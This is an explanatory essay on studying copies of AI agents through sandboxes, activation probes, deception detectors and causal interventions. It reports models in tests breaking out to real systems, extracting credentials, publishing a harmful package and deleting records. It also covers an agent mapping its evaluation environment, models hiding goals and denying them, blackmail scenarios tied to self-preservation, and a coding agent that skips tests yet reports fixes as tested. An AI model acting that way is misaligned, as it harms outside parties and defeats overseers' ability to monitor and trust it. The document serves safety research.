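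In the runs with the most serious impact, a model extracted real credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. According to Anthropic, the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to its own sensitive systems or its customers' data.

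A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised Anthropic because the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In its later assessment, Anthropic also reported that one model had deleted records at a real company, the kind of damage a sealed environment is meant to prevent.

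Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had said the models attacked real systems because they believed, as they had written in their reasoning, that these were part of a simulation. It then reran the models from points in the recorded transcripts with altered evidence. The model behind the harmful package often carried on even when there were clearer signs that the environment was real. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, in which a model took unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so no sandbox failed.

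The two companies' failures call for different checks. A program that tries to reach a few outside addresses before each test would probably have exposed Anthropic's open connection on the first day, but it might well have missed OpenAI's problem, because the way out was through a permitted service. OpenAI's main response is to put two independent layers of network isolation around its high-risk tests. According to InfoCity's Russian-language report *Anthropic разработал тест Siren, проверяющий склонность ИИ-агентов к побегу и нарушению правил* (2026), Anthropic's newer Siren test gives models a deliberately leaky sandbox inside a second environment with no network.

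### What a sandboxed agent can find out

An agent can learn about the world outside its sandbox without escaping. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in one of its sandboxes and asked it to find out as much as it could about where it was and why. At first the agent had no network access apart from internal connections to language models. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified AISI by name, worked out an employee's full name from a username in the network settings, and identified the cloud provider and much of how AISI handled requests to its models. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, and from these the agent reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research.

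AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. The agent also concluded that it was being tested. Removing more detail might not have prevented this, since an unusually empty computer is itself a clue.

AISI had asked the agent to explore, so the study does not show how often an agent would do this unasked. It also does not show a failure of noninterference, because the information flowed into the sandbox and no running agent outside it changed. But an agent that knows it is in a test may behave differently, and one that knows the network's layout can better guess where to look for a way out. Before starting a copy, analysts would do well to remove usernames, internal addresses and lists of other projects, and to assume they have missed some.

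### What copying adds

A second copy of the weights is another place they can be stolen from, and a thief can run the model without the company's monitoring or rules. After the July incident, OpenAI reported that it had locked down the weights of the models involved by 23 July, but it found another saved version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July. A company that makes copies freely needs a list of where they are. Theft does less harm if anyone can already download the model's weights, although the company's own fine-tuning and the agent's memory may still be valuable.

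Lampson mentions limiting how much information covert channels can carry as an easy but partial remedy. The same idea works for model weights because they are so large. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. If the study machine can send out only 10,000 bytes per second, sending a 50,000-byte report takes 5 seconds, while sending the weights takes 162 days. The limit does not stop someone from walking off with a disk, and it does not protect short secrets such as passwords, which can be sent almost at once.

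The recordings need protection as well. A coding agent's context can hold customer data, private code and working passwords. If the copy starts with the original's passwords, it can log in to anything the original could, so the analysts should replace them with dummies before running the copy. Recordings of an accident can be more sensitive than ordinary ones. Anthropic's test transcripts included credentials and data from organisations that had never agreed to take part, and to protect those organisations Anthropic at first withheld all but one of the transcripts.

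A running copy may also have interests of its own, though nobody knows whether language models have experiences or whether anything can go well or badly for them. If it does, putting it through an unpleasant situation 1,000 times may be worse than doing so once, though it isn't clear whether to count 1,000 subjects or one subject 1,000 times. If it doesn't, precautions taken for its sake waste a little time. Asking the copy doesn't help much, because its training shaped its answers and the analysts may have altered it since.

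Analysts can still avoid distressing scenarios that their experiment does not need, and stop repeating a run once they have enough data. Deciding whether to delete the copy is harder. Theft and privacy are good reasons to erase it as soon as the study ends, but if the copy has an interest in continuing, that would be a reason to keep it. Deletion usually leaves the original weights intact, but it erases the copy's own memory and context.

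The table compares these risks across the four ways of studying a copy, from reading its files to giving it working tools.

| Risk | Reading files | Reading recorded activations | Replay with tools off | Working tools in a sealed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental change to the running agent | Very low if originals are read-only | Very low if originals are read-only | Low, unless both share memory or a cache | Higher if both share storage or passwords |
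| Damage to outside systems | None, unless opening a file runs code hidden in it | None from the probe | None directly, since the copy can only produce text | Serious if the isolation fails |
| Interrupted service | Negligible | Low, but recomputing activations needs chips | Moderate if both share chips | Moderate, and the copy can overload shared services |
| Copy learns about its surroundings | None | None | Only from the text it receives | High |
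| Text misleads an AI analyst | Possible, through notes and instructions | Low if the analyst sees only numbers | Possible, through old and new text | Possible, and the copy can plant text for the purpose |
| Theft of weights | Only if the files include them | None extra if the activations are already saved | One more set to guard | One more set to guard, next to an agent with tools |
| Exposure of private data | Notes, memory and instructions | Activations and the text behind them | The full recorded context | The full context and anything the copy collects |
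| Copy's possible interests | Nothing runs | Nothing runs unless analysts recompute | Arises for each replay | Arises most, because runs are longest |

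## What reading recorded activations can show

Before running the copy, the coding company's analysts can study the activations they saved from past runs. They would normally use a probe to check whether the skipped tests leave a recognisable trace inside the network, and whether the suspected direction *d* is that trace.

### Fitting and testing a probe

The analysts first have to choose which activations to use. In a model with 80 layers, a run of 100,000 tokens produces eight million lists of numbers, and most have nothing to do with testing. A sensible choice is the token just after the agent's last edit, before it has either run the tests or skipped them. At a later token, the context already shows whether the tests ran, and a probe could score well by detecting that alone.

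How well a probe works can depend heavily on where in the text the activations are read. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes for whether a model recognises a test without saying so. They worked best just before the model began its reasoning, but even there the best probe had a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks (guessing gives 0.5). Later in the reasoning, scores on two of the benchmarks were close to chance.

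Some layers also work better than others, and nobody knows in advance which will work best. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) trains a probe at each of six depths, between 25% and 85% of the way through the network, and keeps the one that does best on a second dataset from a different source. The chosen probes for six concepts had AUROCs from 0.71 (deceptiveness) to 0.97. Analysts should not choose the layer by its score on the final test data, because the best score from 80 tries is partly luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing the layer using only the training data.

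Next, the analysts label their examples. This is easy for skipped tests, because a script can label a run 1 if its log contains no test command after the last edit, and 0 otherwise. Labeling what a model believes or intends is much harder.

The probe itself is a short formula:

*p* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of the same length, and *b* is a single number. The sigmoid converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, which the analysts treat as the probability *p* that the agent will skip its tests. For each example, the software computes a penalty of −log *p* if the label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) if it is 0, then adjusts *w* and *b* to make the average penalty as small as possible. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. If a probe outputs 0.01 for a run that did skip its tests,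 the penalty for that run is 4.6. The model's own weights don't change. The analysts can then scale *w* to length one and compare it with *d*. If *w* · *d* is close to 1, the two directions are nearly the same.

They then test the probe on runs it was not fitted to. Two runs on the same bug are nearly duplicates, so it is best to hold whole projects out of training. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study of probes for deception, used different source prompts for its training and validation examples.

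Finally, the analysts need a cut-off above which the probe raises an alarm, and mistakes in setting it can be serious. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated an earlier study of a deception probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

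### Searching without labels

A probe finds only what the analysts thought to label. They could instead go through the network's neurons one by one and see what makes each of them active, but Sharkey and colleagues note that a single neuron seems to respond to several kinds of thing. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to get around this. Training teaches it to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

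*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

The dictionary usually has many more directions than *h* has entries, and the training penalises large amounts *f*, so most of the amounts are zero for any given token. The analysts collect the passages where one direction is strongly active and guess what it represents. They might find a direction for "this command will be slow" that nobody thought to look for. But the guess can be wrong, and the sum always leaves out part of *h*. Sharkey and colleagues also say that current methods for splitting up a network lack solid theoretical foundations.

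If the agent began skipping tests after an update, analysts can run the same recorded text through the old and new models and subtract one set of activations from the other. Fine-tuning can leave clear traces in activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), each of 20 fine-tuned versions of a model had one of five hidden words, such as "moon" or "leaf". Probes could identify a version's hidden word even when its answer had nothing to do with that word. But each word was used in a separate set of four versions, so the probes may have detected some other trace of the training rather than the word itself.

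### A rare behaviour and its false alarms

A probe for skipped tests would be of little use on its own, because a log search finds every run without a test command. A probe would be more useful for behavior that a search misses. For example, the agent might sometimes run only tests that its edit could not have affected, then report the fix as tested. An engineer might need 20 minutes to check a run for this.

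Say that 20 of the agent's 10,000 runs in a month contain this behaviour, and that the probe flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. That gives

0.90 × 20 = 18 correct alarms, and 0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200 false ones.

Only 18 of the 218 alarms, or 8%, are correct, and checking them all takes an engineer about 73 hours. Yet this is an accurate probe by most standards, since it classifies 90% of the bad runs and 98% of the good ones correctly. In general, if a share *r* of runs contains the behaviour, and the probe flags a share *t* of those runs and a share *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are correct is

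*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

When *r* is tiny, the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on *f*. For half the alarms to be correct here, the probe could flag only 0.18% of the good runs.

Checking every step makes a false alarm more likely. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of steps and a run has 50 steps, about 40% of harmless runs will set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). This assumes the errors are independent. They probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower the figure.

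The probe is still useful for deciding which runs to read, because one in 12 flagged runs contains the behaviour, compared with one in 500 overall. But a flag alone is not a good reason to conclude anything about a single run. The behaviour's rarity also makes the probe hard to train, because the company gets only 20 real examples a month. It could make more by instructing a copy to misbehave, but a probe trained on those examples may not detect behaviour that nobody asked for.

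### When a readable pattern plays no part in behaviour

If the probe for skipped tests does well on held-out runs, the analysts know that something in the activations correlates with skipping. It could be the topic, if the agent mostly skips tests when it is correcting documentation, or the wording, if the team with the slowest tests happens to write the shortest bug reports. Or the network may compute something related to skipping, such as how long the tests would take, that has no effect on what the agent does next.

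Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the text helps show whether the probe detects more than topic and wording. *Why2Speak* makes this comparison for a model's decision whether to intervene, using a simple classifier based on which words occur in the prompt. Before the model had reasoned, probes did only modestly better than the text classifier, so much of their success could have come from the prompt. After the reasoning, they did substantially better. Even then, the comparison shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

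*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, by Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind (2021), demonstrated the difference between watching and testing with some very small agents. The researchers used a simulator that could rewind a run, change something and let it continue. In one of their six cases, an agent had to fetch a pill from the left or right end of a T-shaped maze. The floor was either grass or sand, and each type of floor always went with the same pill location. Agent A had trained only on mazes with this pairing, while agent B had trained on every combination of floor and side.

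When the researchers just watched, both agents went left 99.6% of the time if the pill was on the left. The researchers then placed the pill independently of the floor. In the notation of causal inference, *do*(*R* = left) means that the experimenter puts the reward on the left, whatever else is going on. With *T* for the end the agent chose, the results were

P(*T* = left | *do*(*R* = left)) = 0.536 for A and 0.996 for B.

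A had been following the floor, which would make a probe's results misleading as well. A's activations must carry some information about the floor, and in the original mazes the floor indicates where the pill is. A probe trained to predict the pill's position could therefore be almost perfect on an agent that ignores the pill.

Another maze tested whether agents remembered a cue given at the start. One agent had internal memory, while the other had none and kept track of the cue by staying close to one wall. Both nearly always reached the correct end. When the researchers pushed them to the opposite wall, the agent with memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time, and the other succeeded 10.7% or 0.4% of the time, depending on the cue. In a third case, an agent trained only with rewards in the southern part of a room. It collected 96.5% of the rewards in an ordinary test, but 23% when the researchers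 moved the rewards to the north.

In a fourth case, a red and a blue agent stepped left or right at the same moment, one of them copying the other. From observation alone, each agent was equally likely to be the leader. The researchers then forced red to go left, and if blue still went right, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 82%. The remaining cases covered what an agent would have done if a different gate had opened, and why one agent picks up a key only when a door is closed while another always picks it up. An analyst with a simulator can answer the gate question by rerunning the episode. An analyst with only one recorded run needs prior knowledge of similar agents, and Déletang and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the resulting answer.

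These examples were built so that observation would fail. Real logs are messier, which helps. If the coding agent has sometimes run its tests after a very small edit, the analysts can check in those runs whether the probe's score tracks small edits or skipped tests. But they can test only the explanations they have thought of, and only if the logs contain the right comparison.

### Whether activations add anything to the transcript

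Activations can contain information that the text does not. Because the company already keeps transcripts, saving or recomputing activations is worthwhile only for this extra information. Oldfield and colleagues added a random direction to a model's activations, with either a plus or a minus sign, and trained monitors that could recover the sign even though the text contained no trace of it.

It is less clear whether activations help predict real behaviour. Oldfield and colleagues cite recent studies in which predictors that used activations did no better than predictors that used only text. They also tried a much simpler measure, the gap between the model's log-probabilities for its two possible answers. In the task where a hint could change the model's moral judgement, this gap had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, not far below the full monitors. It did much worse, by as much as 0.275, on cases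 where paraphrasing the input changed the effect of the hint. But the gap takes almost no storage, so analysts should check whether their probe beats it.

Lying is a natural test of what activations can show, because a false denial and an honest one can use exactly the same words. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested four lie detectors. Two were probes, a third used the probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions, and the fourth was a separate language model that judged the tested model's written reasoning and answer. Across 31 models instructed to lie about trivia, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

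Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it. One believed the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender. Many earlier models built for such tests may never have believed the opposite of what they said, so results on them are hard to interpret. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only examples where the model's reasoning showed the belief.

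On these models, median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for one probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The method with unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected examples where the reasoning revealed the lie. The probes' AUROCs fell less, to 0.75 for both, so the drop in accuracy may be partly due to a cut-off set on ordinary chat that did not suit these models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

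Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with more data and larger probes. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a false statement that contradicts information the model should have, such as an earlier tool result. All their probes use six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The simplest fits the formula above separately at each layer and averages the results. The largest is a small neural network with about seven million weights that combines activations across layers and tokens.

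Researchers tested these probes on agents that had an ordinary job and, in some runs, an instruction to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They then compared the probe's scores when the answer was filled in as "Yes" and as "No". This method requires a copy of the model to process the added text, so it goes beyond reading recorded activations.

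The best probes had AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on the two sets of tasks, and the strongest text monitors had 97.7% and 97.6%. The difference was bigger at the low false-alarm rates that matter for rare behaviour. In one set of tasks, with cut-offs that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 73% of the steps after the side task had begun, while the same model caught 30% when judging its own transcripts. But when the agent was Kimi K3, a text monitor based on GPT-6.1 Sol caught slightly more than the best probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the cut-offs on the same runs they used for testing, which probably overstates how well all the detectors work.

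The text monitors did not get the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, so the results don't show that activations work better than a full transcript. Some of the probes' advantage could come from the hidden instruction in the agent's context. That can't explain all of it, because steps before the agent started the side task counted as harmless, and a probe that only detected the instruction would have flagged those steps too.

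Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. They asked each model whether it had a particular goal, sometimes one it had and sometimes one it did not. The probes' AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% on five of the eight, 81% and 83% on the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 63% on one that underperformed at maths. These figures are not directly comparable with the balanced accuracies above, because AUROC needs no cut-off. The figures also cover only denials for which the model's reasoning agreed with the label. The probabilities that the models gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether they had been truthful needed no training and did about as well as the probes, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the largest probe.

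The eighth model had a hidden goal only when its system prompt described the user as a business customer. With that prompt, the probes separated its false denials from its honest ones almost perfectly, but they caught only 2% of its denials when the prompt described a free user. Perhaps the model represented those denials as true. A probe that detects nothing in a record therefore provides little evidence about situations the record does not include. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite a study in which access to a model's internals gave an AI auditing agent no advantage, and they warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

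The evidence supports the coding company using a probe, along with the transcript and the model's answer probabilities, to choose which runs to read. The evidence is too weak to establish what the agent believed when it reported a bug as fixed.

### An AI that nobody runs

Despite these limits, some people would rather only read the AI and never run it. Their argument comes from debates about AI boxing, which LessWrong's *AI Boxing* describes as isolating a powerful AI from the world except for limited communication with a human. The usual worry is that the AI will persuade that person to let it out. *Dissected boxed AI*, an online forum post, asks why anyone would switch on a dangerous AI, since source code in text files that nobody can execute poses no risk.

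The post compares keeping such an AI to keeping samples of smallpox, which scientists study to prevent future outbreaks. Inspecting the code would reveal many faults. To find the rest, researchers could cut the AI into modules too small to be dangerous and test each one separately. If they had to run the whole system again, they could wipe its memory first, so that it would repeat the mistake that had exposed it.

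Commenters on the post point out that a modern AI consists of a small amount of code and a huge trained model that people can't read. If an inspection finds nothing wrong, the researchers still don't know whether the AI is safe and have to decide what to do next. Modules are also hard to test alone because they may exchange huge amounts of numbers, and one given unrealistic numbers may behave unrealistically. Wiping the memory helps only if the AI's first visible mistake is survivable, and an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating would not make a small mistake first.

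Recorded activations partly solve the problem with modules. They include the numbers that one layer passed to the next, so analysts can feed a single layer realistic inputs without starting the agent. But the inputs are realistic only for situations the agent has already been in, and analysts usually worry more about new ones.

A more basic objection is that any network worth using will be too large for a person to understand fully, and the parts that analysts haven't explained also affect what the agent does. One proposed answer is to have a program called a model checker try to prove that the whole network, including the parts nobody can interpret, has some precisely stated property. People would need to understand the much smaller program that verifies the proof, and have good reason to trust it, but they would not need to understand the proof itself.

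It is not yet known whether analysts could prove that a large network has a given property. They would also have to state the property precisely. "Never reports a bug as fixed without a test run" is fairly easy to write down, though a proof would have to cover every context the agent could receive. "Never misleads the user" is much harder, because someone would first have to define "misleads" in terms a computer can check.

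Another proposal is for researchers to extract knowledge from the network, discard whatever they can't understand, and act on the rest. This seems more promising for knowledge about the world than for skills. A Go program can play far better than anyone could by following an explanation of how it plays, so discarding the unexplained part would lose much of its ability. The coding company has the same difficulty because it wants to keep an agent that fixes bugs in ways its analysts may never fully understand.

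## Testing causes by changing the copy

The coding company can learn why its agent skips tests without understanding the whole agent. Its analysts can start the copy partway through a recorded run, change one thing and see whether the copy still skips tests. If they compare the result with a suitable control, this can show whether the suspected direction contributes to the skipping.

### Ways to change a copy

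The bluntest change is to remove a component, which is called ablation. Analysts set a layer's output, or that of a smaller unit inside a layer, to zero while the model runs. If the behaviour stops, it probably depended on that component. If the behaviour continues, the result is less informative, because the rest of the model can compensate for a removed part. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, cites this as the Hydra effect. A component can therefore contribute in every ordinary run and still look useless when removed. Zero may also be a value that the component never normally produces, so later layers may fail only because the input is unfamiliar.

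Activation patching uses a more realistic value, taken from another run. Suppose the agent worked on the same bug twice and tested its fix only once. The analysts can copy one layer's activations from the tested run into the other and see whether the copy now runs its tests. They can also transplant only the part along the suspected direction *d*. If *h* comes from the run without tests and *g* from the run with them, the new activations are

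*h*′ = *h* + (*g* · *d* − *h* · *d*)*d*.

Everything at right angles to *d* stays as it was.

For a vector *v* and a strength *α*, steering gives

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, compute the steering vector *v* by subtracting the activations on neutral prompts from those on a prompt about a concept. Unlike steering, the damping formula *h* − *α*(*h* · *d*)*d* changes activations more where the direction *d* is more active and leaves them unchanged where it is absent.

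Analysts can also edit text, for example by deleting a note, rewording an instruction or replacing one of the agent's actions. This does not require access to the weights, so customers of a closed model can do it too.

### Damping the suspected direction

Suppose the analysts collect 200 recorded runs in which the agent skipped its tests. For each run, they restart a copy of the agent just after the last edit and count it as skipping if it reports the bug as fixed without first requesting a test run. The copies' tools can stay off because the analysts only need to see whether each copy requests a test run.

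The analysts need to compare the damped copies with a baseline of unaltered copies restarted from the same points. They chose the 200 original runs because the tests were skipped in every one. But the software picks tokens partly at random, so perhaps only 60% of unaltered copies would skip their tests. If the analysts compared the damped copies with the originals, an intervention that had no effect would then seem to prevent 40% of the skipping.

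They also need a sham intervention, which follows the same steps as the real one but should change nothing. Here it would be the damping software with *α* set to 0. If the sham copies behave differently from the baseline, the software itself is disturbing the model, for instance by changing the order of arithmetic.

The next control is a random change of equal size, because almost any disturbance might make an agent behave differently. For a random direction *r*, the control is *h* − *α*(*h* · *d*)*r*, which subtracts a vector exactly as long as the one in the real intervention. Damping *r* with the original formula would remove almost nothing. In a list of 8,192 numbers, a random direction is nearly at right angles to *h*, so *h* · *r* is typically only about 1/90 of the length of *h*.

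Ferrara argues that a random vector of equal length is still not an adequate control, because it usually disturbs a model's output less than a meaningful one does, which makes the meaningful one look more special than it is. Ferrara therefore adjusts the strength of the random change until it shifts the next-token probabilities as much as the real one does, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is difficult in practice. The random change was close to its target for one model (0.231 against 0.234) but about 40% too strong for another (0.080 against 0.057). The other six models in the study had only the equal-length control.

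Finally, the analysts try several strengths. They also give the damped copies unrelated tasks, because an agent that can barely write code might stop claiming success for that reason alone. These invented figures show what they might find:

| Strength *α* | Skips tests, *d* damped | Skips tests, random change | Unrelated tasks solved, *d* damped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sham) | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 52% | 60% | 80% |
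| 0.5 | 41% | 58% | 79% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 57% | 73% |
| 1 | 22% | 52% | 58% |

The full strength gives the lowest rate of skipping, but it damages the agent. The result at 0.5 is more convincing because the copies skip their tests 17 points less often than with the random change, with a standard error of about 5 points, and still solve nearly as many unrelated tasks. The steady fall in skipping is further evidence that *d* matters, since removing more of a direction that matters should usually have a larger effect. But 41% of the copies still skip their tests, so *d* is at most part of the cause.

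Ferrara's full protocol combines these controls to test whether models can report changes to their own computation. Ferrara first runs the unaltered model on a question from an ordinary benchmark and saves the result. Ferrara then alters one internal object by zeroing it, scaling it, adding noise or replacing it with an activation from elsewhere, and runs the model again. Matching runs use the sham and the random change instead. The change can stay active throughout or stop before the model answers the experimenter's question, which matters because an active change can distort how the model reads that question. The controls are useful for nearly any experiment on a copy.

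### Replacing one action

An agent sometimes succeeds on a second try by luck, so experiments on actions need a baseline too. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built one into the score. They had small models do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds for late deliveries, and kept 62 runs that reliably failed. Another model, the diagnoser, reads a failed run, picks one step and writes one replacement action.

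The software then reruns every action before that step and checks that each tool result matches the recording exactly. Five times, it performs the replacement and lets the original agent continue by itself. It does the same from that step another five times with the agent's original action. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the original action. The software deletes explanatory text from the replacement so that the diagnoser can't pass advice to the agent.

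When Canale and Soulis chose steps at random and repeated the original action, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. In a simple count, these successes would have been credited to the diagnosis, but the subtraction brought the score to −0.6 points. They had already discarded failed runs that often succeeded when restarted, but they had tested each run at only one step. The remaining runs succeeded 3.5% of the time from that step, so a baseline measured at one step can evidently be quite wrong for another.

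The 13 diagnosers' scores ranged from +32.3 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to +51.3 (Grok 4.7), though the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. For five of the 62 failures, no model produced a successful repair.

In one failed run, the agent's email to a customer was missing something. Nine diagnosers rewrote the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once after its original email. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded three times instead of none. When Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, the agent failed all five times, although it succeeded three times when it repeated its original refund. Without that baseline, the correction would have looked useless rather than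 harmful. With only five attempts, though, a single extra success changes the score by 20 points. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all the failures twice, it chose the same step 74% of the time, and its scores on individual failures differed by 21 points on average.

A repair can also succeed without identifying the original cause, as Canale and Soulis point out. In the coding company's case, a diagnoser could insert a test command just before the agent's final report. This would fix the behaviour every time without explaining why the agent had left the command out.

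Canale and Soulis also asked models to watch runs step by step, with one chance to replace an irreversible action and without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol had scored +45.2 when it read the whole failed run, but only +30.6 on the same failures when it had to step in live. It tended to step in early and make the agent look something up, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks.

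### Putting words into the copy's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that editing this reasoning to test its effect can give a misleading answer. Such an edit might be adding the sentence "I should run the tests first" to the copy's reasoning to see whether it then runs them first.

Researchers used one test scenario in which models threaten to expose someone's affair, apparently to protect themselves, and another in which models report wrongdoing to outsiders. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model's reasoning in other runs. None had much effect on how often the model made the threat or reported the wrongdoing.

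Macar and colleagues then had the model continue from the same point many times and kept the sentences it wrote that had the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some kinds of sentence eliminated the behaviour. Inserted text from elsewhere often reads as out of place, and the models ignored it or soon overrode it. In the blackmail scenario, though, handwritten sentences changed the plan in the next few lines about 65% of the time, nearly as often as the model's own sentences (67%), but the models tended to return to their original decision.

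This comparison may be slightly biased toward the model's own sentences. Macar and colleagues selected them with a program that measures similarity of meaning, and a selected sentence may also contain the start of a new plan, which the handwritten one lacks. Still, if one sentence has no effect, the analysts should not conclude that the idea in it has no influence. It would be better to sample continuations until the copy produces the idea of running the tests on its own. If that happens only once in 50 attempts, collecting 100 examples would take about 5,000 attempts.

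When a sentence is deleted, the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and counted how many rounds this took. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely affected whether the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. Likewise, the coding agent may write that an edit is too small to need testing but skip the tests for another reason.

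If analysts delete something from the context halfway through a run, the reasoning it has already influenced is still there. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They selected reasoning that never mentioned the hint, moved the first part of it to the same question without the hint, and had the model finish. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. So when the analysts delete the note about the forty-minute test suite, they should restart the copy from before it read the note.

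### Rearranging what the agent remembers

Deleting a note shows whether it affects the agent's decision, but not why. The agent may be responding to the recorded duration, the project's name or the note's position at the top of the file. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate these possibilities by rearranging an agent's stored history and having the agent make the same decision again.

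Suppose strategy A scored 0.9 in the past and strategy B scored 0.1. Xu and colleagues can swap the scores, so that B appears to have done well. They can move a strategy and its score together to another place in the list. They can rename the strategies everywhere, including in the menu the agent chooses from. Or they can move the names and leave the scores in place, which changes both the order of the strategies and the score each one has. An agent that follows the scores will respond to the swap, but not to the renaming or to moving a strategy together with its score.

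The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on a choice among four ways of collecting data, with 24 past results in its context. Because a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they asked everything twice and subtracted the disagreement between answers to the same arrangement from the disagreement between arrangements. After this correction, swapping the scores changed 80.7% of decisions, and moving intact pairs changed none.

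In a more realistic test, the model had to fix 24 code bugs, each with 12 candidate patches and a record of four earlier attempts. Swapping the recorded results changed its first choice of patch 60.4% of the time but its final choice only 16.7%, presumably because it could test patches and recover from a bad start. The average score on hidden tests still fell from 1.000 to 0.875. The model recovered much less well when it had to plan a series of experiments. It ran three new experiments, but the swapped history still changed 87.5% of its final choices, and the average score fell from 0.618 to 0.359. A random search given the same false history scored 0.443.

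Some memory systems depend on the order of events even if the model does not. Xu and colleagues tested one that discards the oldest entries when it is full. Loading the same events in a different order changed which ones the system kept, and this changed more than half of the later decisions. Average decision quality barely changed, from 0.673 to 0.668, so a team that checked only the score after restoring a backup would probably not have noticed that the decisions were different.

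The coding company could use the same method if the agent's notes list test durations for several projects. The analysts would swap the durations and leave everything else unchanged. If the agent then skips the tests for whichever project is now listed at forty minutes, it is responding to the duration. If it still skips the original project's tests, the cause is something else about that project. Xu and colleagues used short lists with clear scores. Ordinary notes are messier, so the analysts would have to check that a swapped duration doesn't contradict another sentence in the file.

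### Whether the copy notices

The copy may run its tests because it has detected the tampering, even if the analysts have damped the wrong direction.

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced experiments on whether models can notice such changes, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes them in detail. The experimenter tells the model that someone may inject a "thought" into its network and asks whether it detects one. In some trials, the software adds a vector for a concept such as "dust" or "poetry" to the activations. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100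 trials without an injection, it never claimed to have detected one.

At lower strengths, the model usually didn't detect the concept, and at high ones it raved about the concept or wrote nonsense. Random vectors needed a much greater strength than concepts did, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100.

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, and about 75% of Qwen3-235B's wrong guesses were "apple". The models seem to detect that something is unusual without identifying it. Some of the detections may also reflect a general tendency to agree with odd statements. With one of the settings that worked best, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the best settings,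 it still reported real injections more often than it agreed with either of those statements. At many other layers, it reported an injection in a different model as often as in itself.

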